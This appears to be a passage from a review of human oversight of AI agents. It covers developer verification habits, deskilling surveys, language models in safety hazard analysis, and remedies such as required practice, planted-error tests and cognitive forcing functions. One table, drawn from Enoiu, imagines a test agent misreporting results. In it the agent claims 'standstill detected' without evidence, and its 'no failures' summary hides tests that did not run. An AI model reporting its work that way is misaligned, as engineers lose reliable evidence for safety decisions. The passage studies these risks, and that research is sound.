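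*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with them, watching them run and reviewing the results. They rarely watched agents run, possibly because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. How thoroughly they reviewed the results depended on the project. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" when building a demo.

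When they could not check everything, the developers used four shortcuts. Each could miss the ice problem in the braking example.

| Shortcut | Why it could miss the ice problem |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan and assume that the code follows it | The plan repeats the faulty requirement |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests come from the same requirement |
| Skim the changes or the agent's summary | The code looks normal, because the fault is a missing condition |
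| Trust the agent on unfamiliar technology | The reviewer does not know what a sensor reading of zero can mean |

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit", but they may not have known enough to find a fault. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if both gave the same answer. That can catch an occasional slip, but two agents that start from the same faulty requirement may well give the same wrong answer.

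Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce too much for anyone to follow completely. The interviews are good evidence that experienced developers at well-resourced companies take these shortcuts. But a sample of 17 is too small to show how common the shortcuts are, and nobody counted the errors that got through.

### Who checks, and why

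Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough to make people check its work. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practise "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. They were split equally between professional developers, novices and people without programming training. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's flaws, but only about 45% of the professionals said they always checked it before use. The untrained group was the only one that included people who said they never checked.

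When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without it, people's group no longer predicted how often they checked. People who did more coding without AI checked more often. Regular practice may help people stay able to check, or conscientious people may both practise more and check more.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week and collected 936 examples of their AI use at work. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), people with more confidence in the AI tended to think less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills tended to think more critically.

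The survey measured confidence and effort together and changed neither, so it does not show that trusting AI makes people careless. Suppose an agent gives a reviewer two changes, one that renames a variable and one that alters when the brakes release. She has more confidence in the agent on the rename and sensibly thinks less about it, but the task explains both. Lee and colleagues accounted for some differences between tasks and between people, but could not measure them all. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Lee calls it only "plausible" that high confidence in AI lowers perceived effort.

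The survey also relied on people's own reports of how much they thought, and thinking less does not always mean missing more errors. The experiments in which researchers deliberately gave radiologists wrong advice are much better evidence that relying on a tool can cause errors.

### From writing code to checking it

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers who used AI in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 participants, the second had 101, and 95 people took both. In April, 82% said they spent less time writing code when using AI. Among those who took both surveys, the balance of work had shifted significantly from designing, writing and restructuring code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it.

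In April, engineers reported only a modest shift in the time they spent reviewing code, with an average rating of 3.15 on a scale where 3 means no change. Vella and Blincoe suggest that many may not count checking an AI's suggestions as reviewing. If so, surveys that cover only "code review" will miss some of the checking engineers do.

In both surveys, 84% said AI had made them more productive. But the share who felt it had worsened their mental effort, their concentration or the feedback they got while working rose from 14% to 27%. The share whose main concern was that AI's code would be hard to maintain rose from 3% to 19%. This fits the lasting rise in code complexity that He and colleagues found in projects that adopted Cursor.

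The engineers' written answers differed on whether they were checking more or less. One said they checked facts much less than they had six months earlier, while another said they now spent more time asking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable. The first engineer may have been right to check less, since 82% of those who answered both surveys had changed their combination of tools and the new ones may have been better. They may instead have grown complacent, and it is impossible to tell which from their answer. The questionnaires also covered the effect of AI on skill, but this paper does not report those answers.

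In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 programmers, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements about their work with and without AI. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I control the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
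| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I review other developers' changes | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

The last two rows can both be true, because someone can fix as many bugs as before by having an agent find them. The ratings therefore do not show how well these programmers would find bugs alone. The ratings do suggest that programmers get less practice at following a program step by step and less often explain a problem to a colleague who might notice what they have missed.

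Programmers with at least five years of experience reported a larger change than less experienced programmers. They may have lost more, or they may remember their earlier work too fondly. Most of the less experienced group had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little to compare their current work with.

### Wider range and less understanding

Some engineers say AI has made them more capable. A backend engineer at Anthropic, who normally works on the parts of a program that users do not see, built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. A colleague said that using AI still required careful thought, and that they learned faster because they could test ideas faster. Others said they now thought more about the product and its users. One participant in Vella and Blincoe's study felt they had become better at understanding new concepts.

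Others describe losses. Another Anthropic engineer said they used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked the AI, so they didn't know enough to answer colleagues' questions from memory. One said that debugging a hard problem used to involve reading a lot of code irrelevant to the problem, which taught them how the system worked. In Vella and Blincoe's study, a participant complained of getting working solutions without understanding why they worked.

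Some of Anthropic's engineers accept losing some of their coding skill. One was sure that their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary. Another said that people who worry about getting rusty assume coding will go back to how it was, which this engineer did not expect. That argument is reasonable for writing code by hand but weaker for the knowledge engineers use to check code, which they need for as long as they are responsible for the result.

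Both the gains and the losses can be real, even for the same engineer. Suppose she catches 80% of the faults in braking code and 40% of those in radar code. If AI lets her take on so much radar work that half the faults she has to catch are in radar code, her overall rate falls from 80% to 60%, although she has lost no skill. She could truthfully say that her range is wider and her judgement as good as ever, but her team would still need a radar expert to review the new work.

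### Whether people would notice a loss

Engineers who say they are as good as ever may be sincere but wrong. For example, someone who no longer thinks of locked wheels when reading "zero" will not notice that the thought is missing. Engineers who say they are getting worse may also be wrong, because writing less code can make them feel rusty even if they don't miss more faults.

In Mali and colleagues' survey, the nine people who had never programmed with AI expected that using it would lower their rating for finding and fixing bugs by 1.78 points, while people who used AI reported a drop of only 0.10. The ratings don't show whether the non-users were too pessimistic or the users failed to notice a decline.

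People can give inconsistent survey answers even to simple questions about themselves. Fawzy and colleagues asked people twice, about four weeks apart, whether they were non-developers, novices or professionals. Of the 96 people whose answers they could match, 25 chose a different category the second time.

Weak evidence suggests that people sometimes sense when they can no longer verify an answer. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and academic staff over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Participants remained confident that their answers to mathematical problems were right, but on harder problems they became less confident that they could prove it. On the hardest problem, fewer than half of the answers were correct. The sample changed between surveys, and the researchers ran no significance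 tests, so the drop in confidence could come from chance or from different people taking part. None of the tasks involved engineering.

Oertel and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence that self-ratings are somewhat informative, since people who rated their understanding of their code higher found planted faults faster. But few surveys cover checking. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use AI for programming and found that only four covered quality assurance. Most of the 35 were short-term and dealt with immediate productivity or single tasks.

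Researchers could learn more by asking about specific actions and comparing the answers with records. For example, they could ask a reviewer whether they opened all forty files in yesterday's change and check the answer against the review tool's log, if there is one. To find out whether engineers can judge their own ability to catch errors, researchers could ask them to predict how many planted faults they will find without AI, then count how many they find.

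## AI help in safety-critical engineering

Hazard analysis depends heavily on engineers' judgement because nobody has a complete list of the ways a product could hurt someone. For the same reason, it is where the effect of AI on that judgement is hardest to measure. Researchers can plant faults in code because they know what the code should do, but planting a missing hazard in an analysis is much harder.

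### Why hazard analysis has no answer key

The right answer in a safety analysis depends on where people use the product. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. The risk is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia. Experts also disagree for good reasons. Siddique expects five experienced engineers analysing the same system to draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes.

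Omissions are the biggest problem because a reviewer can object to a wrong entry in a table but may not notice a missing one. Accidents eventually reveal some omissions, but companies rarely share their accident records because they worry about liability and trade secrets. As a result, engineers elsewhere can't learn from those records.

Siddique contrasts this with programming, where code either passes its tests or fails them. The contrast is too sharp, because the brake-hold code passes its tests but is still dangerous on ice.

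### Two methods, applied to the brake hold

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each part, how it can fail and what would follow. One row for the brake hold might cover a wheel-speed sensor that sticks at zero. The other three sensors still show that the car is moving, so the brakes do not engage, and the engineer rates the effect as minor. That row is correct, but it does not cover problems on ice, which can occur while all four sensors work properly.

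System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for dangerous interactions between parts that may all be working. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, explain its premise that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start this way. It has four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** A loss could be an injured driver, and a hazard could be a sliding car that the driver cannot steer.
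2. **Control structure.** Engineers draw who controls what and which feedback they get. Here the software commands the brakes and the wheel sensors report back to it.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, engineers ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. "Hold the brakes" is dangerous if it is missing on a hill, if the software gives it while the car is sliding, or if it lasts thirty seconds.
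4. **Loss scenarios.** Engineers ask how each unsafe action could come about. In this case, the software takes four zeros to mean that the car has stopped.

The third step makes someone ask when holding the brakes would be dangerous, but that person still has to think of ice. It also produces a lot of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Most of these entries are tedious to write, so it is tempting to hand the work to an AI, but the entry about ice would be among them.

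### What language models got right and wrong

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT (then running GPT-3) 78 yes-or-no questions about a water heater, such as whether opening a valve too early could overheat the water. At least part of the answer was correct and useful in 64% of cases, but 59% of the answers contained something wrong. Only about 35% of the words were both correct and useful. The share of wrong words rose from 11% to 36% as the heater became more complicated.

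The two researchers found the exercise worthwhile because checking ChatGPT's reasons often led them to ideas of their own. But they had named the hazard in advance and told ChatGPT that there were no others. When they left out that second statement in early trials, ChatGPT raised other dangers, such as the water freezing. The 64% therefore does not measure how well ChatGPT finds hazards that nobody has named.

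*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) tested whether ChatGPT could identify the hazards of a telecommunications satellite when given the STPA handbook. None of its answers met the handbook's definition of a hazard. It listed malfunctions of parts, such as the thermal control system, so its output was in effect an FMEA.

Engineers at process plants use a third method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they go through a piping diagram and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or reversed. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini fill in whole worksheets from one diagram. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. To a hurried reviewer, the worksheets would look much like an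 expert's. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards and offered little variety in other ways to reduce risk.

Siddique credits those percentages to Qi and colleagues, but the brake study published under that name is a different one. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of automatic emergency braking. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to work without people, but thought it might outperform experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini did an STPA without human help.

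Siddique reports that in a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 listed needed expert correction. Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results from GPT-4o, partly because they gave it the whole control diagram at once. For an aircraft's wheel brakes, annotators rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful.

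The second result is less impressive than it looks because the prompt included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to those. One was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting data. It has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes, but the annotators still marked it correct and useful. Without those 22, the count is 27 of 50, which is again about half. The aircraft example also comes from the public STPA handbook, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

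The same researchers found a more convincing use when they had the model check 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook for missing links. It found every link marked in the handbook and some that had apparently been overlooked, such as the one between exposing a bystander to radiation and physically injuring them. The model also suggested some wrong links, but a person can dismiss those quickly.

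### Whether newer models do better

We can't tell from these studies how much models have improved, because each used a different system and different graders. Tetteh and colleagues compared models within a single study, in which an AI tool for STPA analysed its own design. They checked its analysis for 29 rules that such a tool should follow, such as logging every request to the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26 of the rules, and a weaker pair of models recovered 15. Capability made a difference here, but a keyword search counted the matches, so a model could earn a match by using the right words even if its analysis was unsound.

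Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 cases from car-industry safety projects, all about cars that produce drive force unexpectedly, and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of them. Each model described what could happen and who was at risk, then rated the danger under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

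Under that standard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could avoid the harm. They then use a fixed table to convert the three ratings into a class. The lowest class requires only ordinary quality management. The other classes run from A to D, with D the strictest.

The models nearly always identified the right people at risk. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models also describe hazards well, but the paper's scores only partly support this. The best score for matching the experts' account of how a scenario leads to an accident was 0.20 out of 1. The scoring may have been harsh, since in one example the experts mention a downhill road that does not appear in the scenario as printed.

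The models were weak at choosing the class. The best macro-F1 score, which weights rare and common classes equally, was 0.261 out of 1. A few simple rules about speed, distance, weather and similar facts scored 0.171. Those rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at rating how well people could avoid the harm. Two engineers who separately reviewed the industry's ratings agreed about 90% of the time. They probably agreed more than they would have without existing ratings to review, but the ratings are evidently more than a matter of taste.

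Some of the mistakes understated the danger. Of the cases that experts had put in classes A to C, the models put 14.9% in the lowest class. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, that share rose to 41.0%. Several models still became more accurate overall, probably because the lowest class is the most common. A company that looked only at accuracy might therefore choose the prompt that makes models underrate more of the serious cases. The class determines how strict the later safety work must be, so a rating that is too low can also remove chances to catch other errors.

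Using a stronger model did not clearly help in this test. GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1 by only 0.001 on the main score, and DeepSeek V4 Flash beat DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, and the data cover only one type of malfunction.

Some researchers instead split the work into smaller steps, such as finding hazards, building scenarios and deriving requirements. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, reviews this approach and describes it as useful. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates an empty entry for every command and every type of unsafe action, and the model must fill it or explain why it does not apply. This stops the model from skipping "hold the brakes when it is dangerous to do so", but the model may still leave out ice when it fills that entry.

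### Siddique's model of who goes first

A company that uses AI for hazard analysis has to decide whether the engineer or the AI lists hazards first. Siddique worries that an engineer who starts from an AI's list will think of fewer hazards outside it, an effect Siddique calls the "competence shadow". This goes further than automation bias, because the list can narrow the engineer's search even when every item on it is correct.

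Siddique models four arrangements and scores each by the share of all safety issues it finds. In the examples, one person alone finds 85% and the AI alone finds 65%.

| Arrangement | Share of issues found |
|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0.85 |
| AI first, then one person reviews | 0.68 |
| People do the analysis, AI helps with formatting and cross-references | 0.84 |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 0.88 |
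| Person first, then AI suggests additions | 0.90 |

When the AI goes first, the reviewer keeps everything it found. For the issues it missed, Siddique multiplies the reviewer's normal 0.85 by four factors:

- 0.8, because the AI's list frames what the reviewer looks for
- 0.3, because most of the reviewer's effort goes into checking the list
- 0.7, because the reviewer drops some findings that the AI did not share
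- 0.6, because managers see a fast first draft and cut the time for the analysis

The AI catches 65% of errors. With the four factors, the reviewer finds only 8.6% of the errors the AI misses, so together they catch 68% (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086). Without those factors, the reviewer would find 85% of the missed errors, and together they would catch 95% (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85).

When the person goes first, the AI can help with the 0.15 that the person misses. Siddique assumes that seeing the person's list reduces the AI's ability to find something new by 30%, and that the person rejects 30% of the AI's valid suggestions. The total is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.90.

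Siddique says that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 0.68 therefore follows from assumed losses and does not show that AI makes hazard analysis worse.

### An uneven comparison

The assumptions also differ between the arrangements. Siddique writes that time pressure affects the person-first arrangement too, but leaves it out of that formula. Applying the same time pressure to each changes the ranking:

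| Arrangement | With full time | With the time cut |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| AI first | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Person first | 0.90 | 0.67 |

It is clearly better for the person to go before the AI when they have full time, but the order hardly matters when their time is cut. Even then, either order is much better than a hurried person working alone. So the gap between 0.68 and 0.90 depends heavily on whether managers take back the time that AI saves.

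The 0.88 for independent work is for three people with the AI, while the 0.85 baseline is for one person without it. For one person with the AI, the same formula gives 0.84, which is below the baseline. That can't be right, because adding the AI's separate findings to a person's list can't remove anything from it. The score drops because the formula subtracts 0.12 for issues that everyone misses, but the baseline doesn't include that deduction. For three people without the AI, the formula still gives 0.88, so the extra people account for almost all of the apparent gain.

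In Siddique's formulas, the outcome depends on the AI's capability as well as on how people use it, contrary to Siddique's claim that it depends entirely on use, "not how capable it is". With Siddique's other values, people using the AI-first arrangement do as well as an unaided person once the AI alone finds about 84% of the issues. The paper gives 74%, which does not follow from its own formula. Above about 91%, the AI-first arrangement becomes the better of the two, because people in the other arrangement keep rejecting good suggestions.

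The nearest measurement comes from the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults, and developers who started from them found 50% in total. These developers therefore found about 14% of the faults ChatGPT had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points), while developers reviewing by hand found 50% of all the faults. If the missed faults were no harder to find than the others, developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews kept about 28% of their usual ability to find what it had missed. Siddique's first three factors together give 17%, so the assumed effect is stronger than the rough estimate of 28%, but not absurd.

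Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers do the same analysis under each arrangement. These studies would need a list of every real hazard, which hazard analysis lacks. Researchers could get closer to such a list by using older products whose hidden hazards have since caused accidents, if neither the engineers nor the AI knew about those accidents.

Most of the research so far evaluates documents. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compares safety documents written by language models with those written by experienced engineers. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) studies AI-generated analyses of a portable water-production system. Studies like these can assess the quality of a model's draft, but not whether an engineer who starts from that draft finds more or fewer hazards.

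### What companies report

Evidence from companies mostly concerns code rather than hazard analysis. In a pilot at the car supplier AUMOVIO, the checking tool received four votes as the most-used tool, while the writing and editing tools received three each. This one-vote lead does not show that developers preferred checking, but they did stay cautious about the AI's code. Only one of the nine developers said that it always followed the company's rules, while five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never.

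Zinovyeva and colleagues let developers start the check themselves because models are unreliable at identifying when their own code needs scrutiny. But the checker only matches patterns in the code's text, so it cannot detect whether a function meets its requirement, let alone whether the requirement is safe. In C++, where the rules depended more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, code by the company's engineers broke 0.84 coding rules per function, compared with 1.25 for code from the best AI configuration. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon Web Services, which sells the cloud services that host the assistant.

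Engineers at other companies also keep a person in charge. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) held focus groups with ten senior experts from four companies that make communications equipment, electronics, energy controls and machinery. The companies' software runs inside physical products, where a fault can injure someone. One expert said that a developer "cannot just take the code" and needs to rewrite it. Another said the model became much better once it had access to the compiler, which reports some kinds of error in code.

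The experts did not know how to certify code from a model that can give a different answer each time. They can archive a compiler for ten years, but not a supplier's language model. If a fault appears in the eighth year, engineers may be unable to reconstruct how the model produced the code, and will have to rely more on people who understand the product.

Sun and Staron list 14 challenges, and losing the ability to catch errors is not among them. The experts in the discussions worried more that people who know the products well lack AI skills. This is only weak evidence that AI won't weaken experts' judgement, because the discussions were about adopting AI and the companies were still evaluating it.

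*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) lists long-term workforce capability among eight things a company should examine before it trusts AI in its engineering. The researchers interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, driver assistance and aviation. A supplier of crew-planning software for airlines said that AI generated 22% of its production code, far below the 75% that Google reports. An architect of driver-assistance systems was aiming for one failure in 100 million hours of operation. One car would have to run for more than 11,000 years to reach that total, so test drives cannot confirm such a rate, and neither can a careful reading of the code.

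Bosch and colleagues propose that companies should match AI's authority to what their checks and people can support, because too much authority creates danger and too little creates needless work. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and the interviews do not show whether companies that follow it catch more errors.

### Twelve ways to over-rely on a test agent

Safety engineers use tests as part of the evidence for approving a release, and agents now choose, write, run and update those tests. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve things that an engineer might accept too readily from such an agent. The right-hand column applies each one to the braking change.

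| What the engineer accepts | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The goal of a test | The agent tests how long the brakes hold, but not whether the car has stopped |
| The testing technique | It tries speeds just above and below zero, but only on dry roads |
| The claim about what a test shows | It reports "standstill detected" when the test showed only four zeros |
| The reason for a test | A sensible explanation accompanies a test that repeats an earlier one |
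| The evidence | The tests ran every line of code, but never with locked wheels |
| The overall argument | The code meets the requirement, so the engineer concludes that it is safe |
| The summary of results | "No failures" hides three tests that did not run |
| The expected result | The agent expects the brakes to hold on ice, because the requirement says so |
| Work passed to another agent | The second agent tested each sensor alone, but never all four together |
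| Regenerated tests | The new set leaves out an old test on a slippery road |
| The agent's silence | The engineer assumes that the agent would have asked for help |
| Updated tests | After a year of small edits, a test no longer checks what its author intended |

Enoiu presents the list as a proposal and says no case-study evidence supports it. Nobody has measured how often engineers make these mistakes or which ones let the most faults through. Some entries overlap, so two observers might classify the same mistake differently. Enoiu also cites research, predating today's agents, in which automatic test generation was often more efficient than experienced engineers but found fewer naturally occurring faults.

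To test the list, Enoiu suggests giving engineers software with known, naturally occurring faults and recording how often they accept an agent's wrong claims, inspect its evidence or overrule it. The study could also measure whether they notice when a test no longer serves its purpose. For the braking change, researchers could have an agent regenerate the tests but leave out the slippery-road test, then count how many engineers ask about the missing test.

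## Ways to keep people able to catch errors

Long before software teams did, nuclear plants and airlines depended on people who rarely have to take over from automation. US regulations require those people to practise, which is a remedy for lost skill. Other measures address deference to the tool or too much work, and some companies may do better by relying on machine checks.

### Required practice

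*Conditions of licenses* in the US Code of Federal Regulations requires a licensed operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of the job under a colleague's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume. Licensed operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, as Gan and Gan describe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to propose changes to its operator rules in April (NRC, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026), but the shift minimum was still in the regulations in July.

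Seven 8-hour shifts are 56 hours, or about 11% of a 520-hour working quarter. An engineer who works 25% faster with an agent but spends 11% of their time working without it produces only about 2% less than if they always used it. If the agent makes them three times as fast, they produce about 7% less, so practice without the agent reduces output more as tools improve.

But the nuclear rule counts hours in the role, regardless of how much of the work was automated. If the rule were copied directly, an engineer could meet it by spending all 56 hours approving an agent's changes. A version for engineers would have to count hours of work done without an agent, such as diagnosing a fault or analysing the hazards of a change.

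*Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires airline pilots to make three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days, and an approved simulator counts. This minimum is low, since the long-haul captains in Haslbeck's simulator study landed more than three times as often as the rule requires, and about a quarter still exceeded the limits for a licence test. Three landings also give little practice in navigation and fault-finding, which Casner's pilots found hardest.

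The evidence for such minimums is indirect. Studies have found that recent practice predicts how accurately pilots fly by hand, but they did not compare pilots who had to meet a minimum with pilots who did not.

Exercises can replace some of the practice that routine work provides. Gan and Gan cite research in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. However, a 2013 NASA study found that pilots' trained responses to predictable emergencies may not carry over to surprises. A braking team that repeatedly rehearses the same sensor failure may therefore learn to handle only that failure. Newcomers also need practice, and can get some while using AI if they ask for explanations and fix errors themselves.

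### The manual flying that nobody counted

A rule that only encourages practice may change little. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to tell whether airlines were doing so.

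The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely or never encountered. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported that figure.

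Pilots' own reports of flying by hand could not show whether their manual skills were good enough. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard.

Tests can also fail to measure the intended skill. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the risk of a mistake. Engineers would have the same incentive to use an agent in a graded review if the rules allowed it.

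The FAA pointed to a 2013 training rule that required more manual manoeuvres and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. It refused to base monitoring training on metrics. The auditors objected that this would leave airlines no measurable way to assess monitoring, the part of a pilot's job most like reviewing an agent's work. The audit describes conditions a decade ago, but a software company could repeat the mistake by encouraging unaided work without recording how much of it its engineers do.

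### Testing people with planted errors

Suppose a maker of braking software wants to know whether its reviewers still catch faults without their AI agent. It mixes 100 changes that each contain one known fault with 100 that specialists have verified as sound, then gives 20 to each of ten reviewers. Together, the reviewers flag 50 of the faulty changes and 5 of the sound ones. Their d′, a measure that combines hits and false alarms, is about 1.64.

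Gan and Gan calculate that d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 with this many cases. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 1.2 to 2.1.

A year later, the reviewers get 200 new changes and flag 35 faulty and 5 sound ones. Their d′ is now 1.26, a drop of 0.38. But the standard error of the difference between two tests of this size is about 0.35 (0.25 × √2), so the drop could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real decline from 50% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 640 faulty and 640 sound changes in each test. At ten minutes per change, each test would take more than 200 hours.

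Even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats every answer as independent, but one careless reviewer affects many answers. The company can save some effort by adding sound changes, which are usually easier to find than faulty ones. With 400 sound changes instead of 100, the standard error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The original test is also large enough to detect a large drop in d′. If the reviewers flagged only 10 of the 100 faulty changes, d′ would fall to 0.36, a much bigger drop than chance would explain.

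Testing the same people with the tool can also show whether the two perform as well together as they should. If reviewers score 1.64 alone and the tool scores 2.5 alone, they should reach about 2.99 together (√(1.64² + 2.5²)), provided that the reviewers' errors are independent of the tool's and they use its evidence fully. If they reach only 2.6, the reviewers may be deferring to the tool or missing the same faults it misses. A tool that gives only a pass or a fail may also cause part of the shortfall, because reviewers can't see how strong its evidence is.

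The results apply only to the kinds of error planted in the test. Reviewers who catch many mistyped timer values may still accept a requirement that doesn't account for ice, so some of the planted errors should be in requirements.

People also tend to try harder in an announced test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest hiding known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's everyday output. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to rate employees. Reviewers might also start looking for canaries instead of real hazards. For brakes, the company would have to keep every planted error out of the code it releases.

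### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If planted errors show that reviewers defer to a tool, one remedy is to have them commit to a view before they see its answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, and a doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

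In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to either make their own choice first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

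| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion, but the overall result hardly changed. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that people with a forcing step were right in about 67% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 72% without one. They seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. That could be worthwhile for brakes, where missing a hazard is far worse than rechecking a sound change.

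The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that commitment is the best step. The participants were also laypeople choosing food. In a later experiment with 373 participants, cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

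Whether the AI or the person gives an opinion first may also matter less than the forcing idea suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This result is for overall accuracy, so the order could still matter in cases where the AI was wrong.

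*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what a clinician tells a model can steer it toward either accurate or harmful advice. Reviewers should therefore record their own view but keep it from the agent until it has answered.

Full commitment takes as much time as an unaided review, plus the time to compare the two verdicts. A quicker version for the braking change would have the reviewer spend five minutes listing situations in which holding the brakes would be dangerous, then open the agent's report. It is unclear whether five minutes is enough to keep the reviewer from deferring to the agent.

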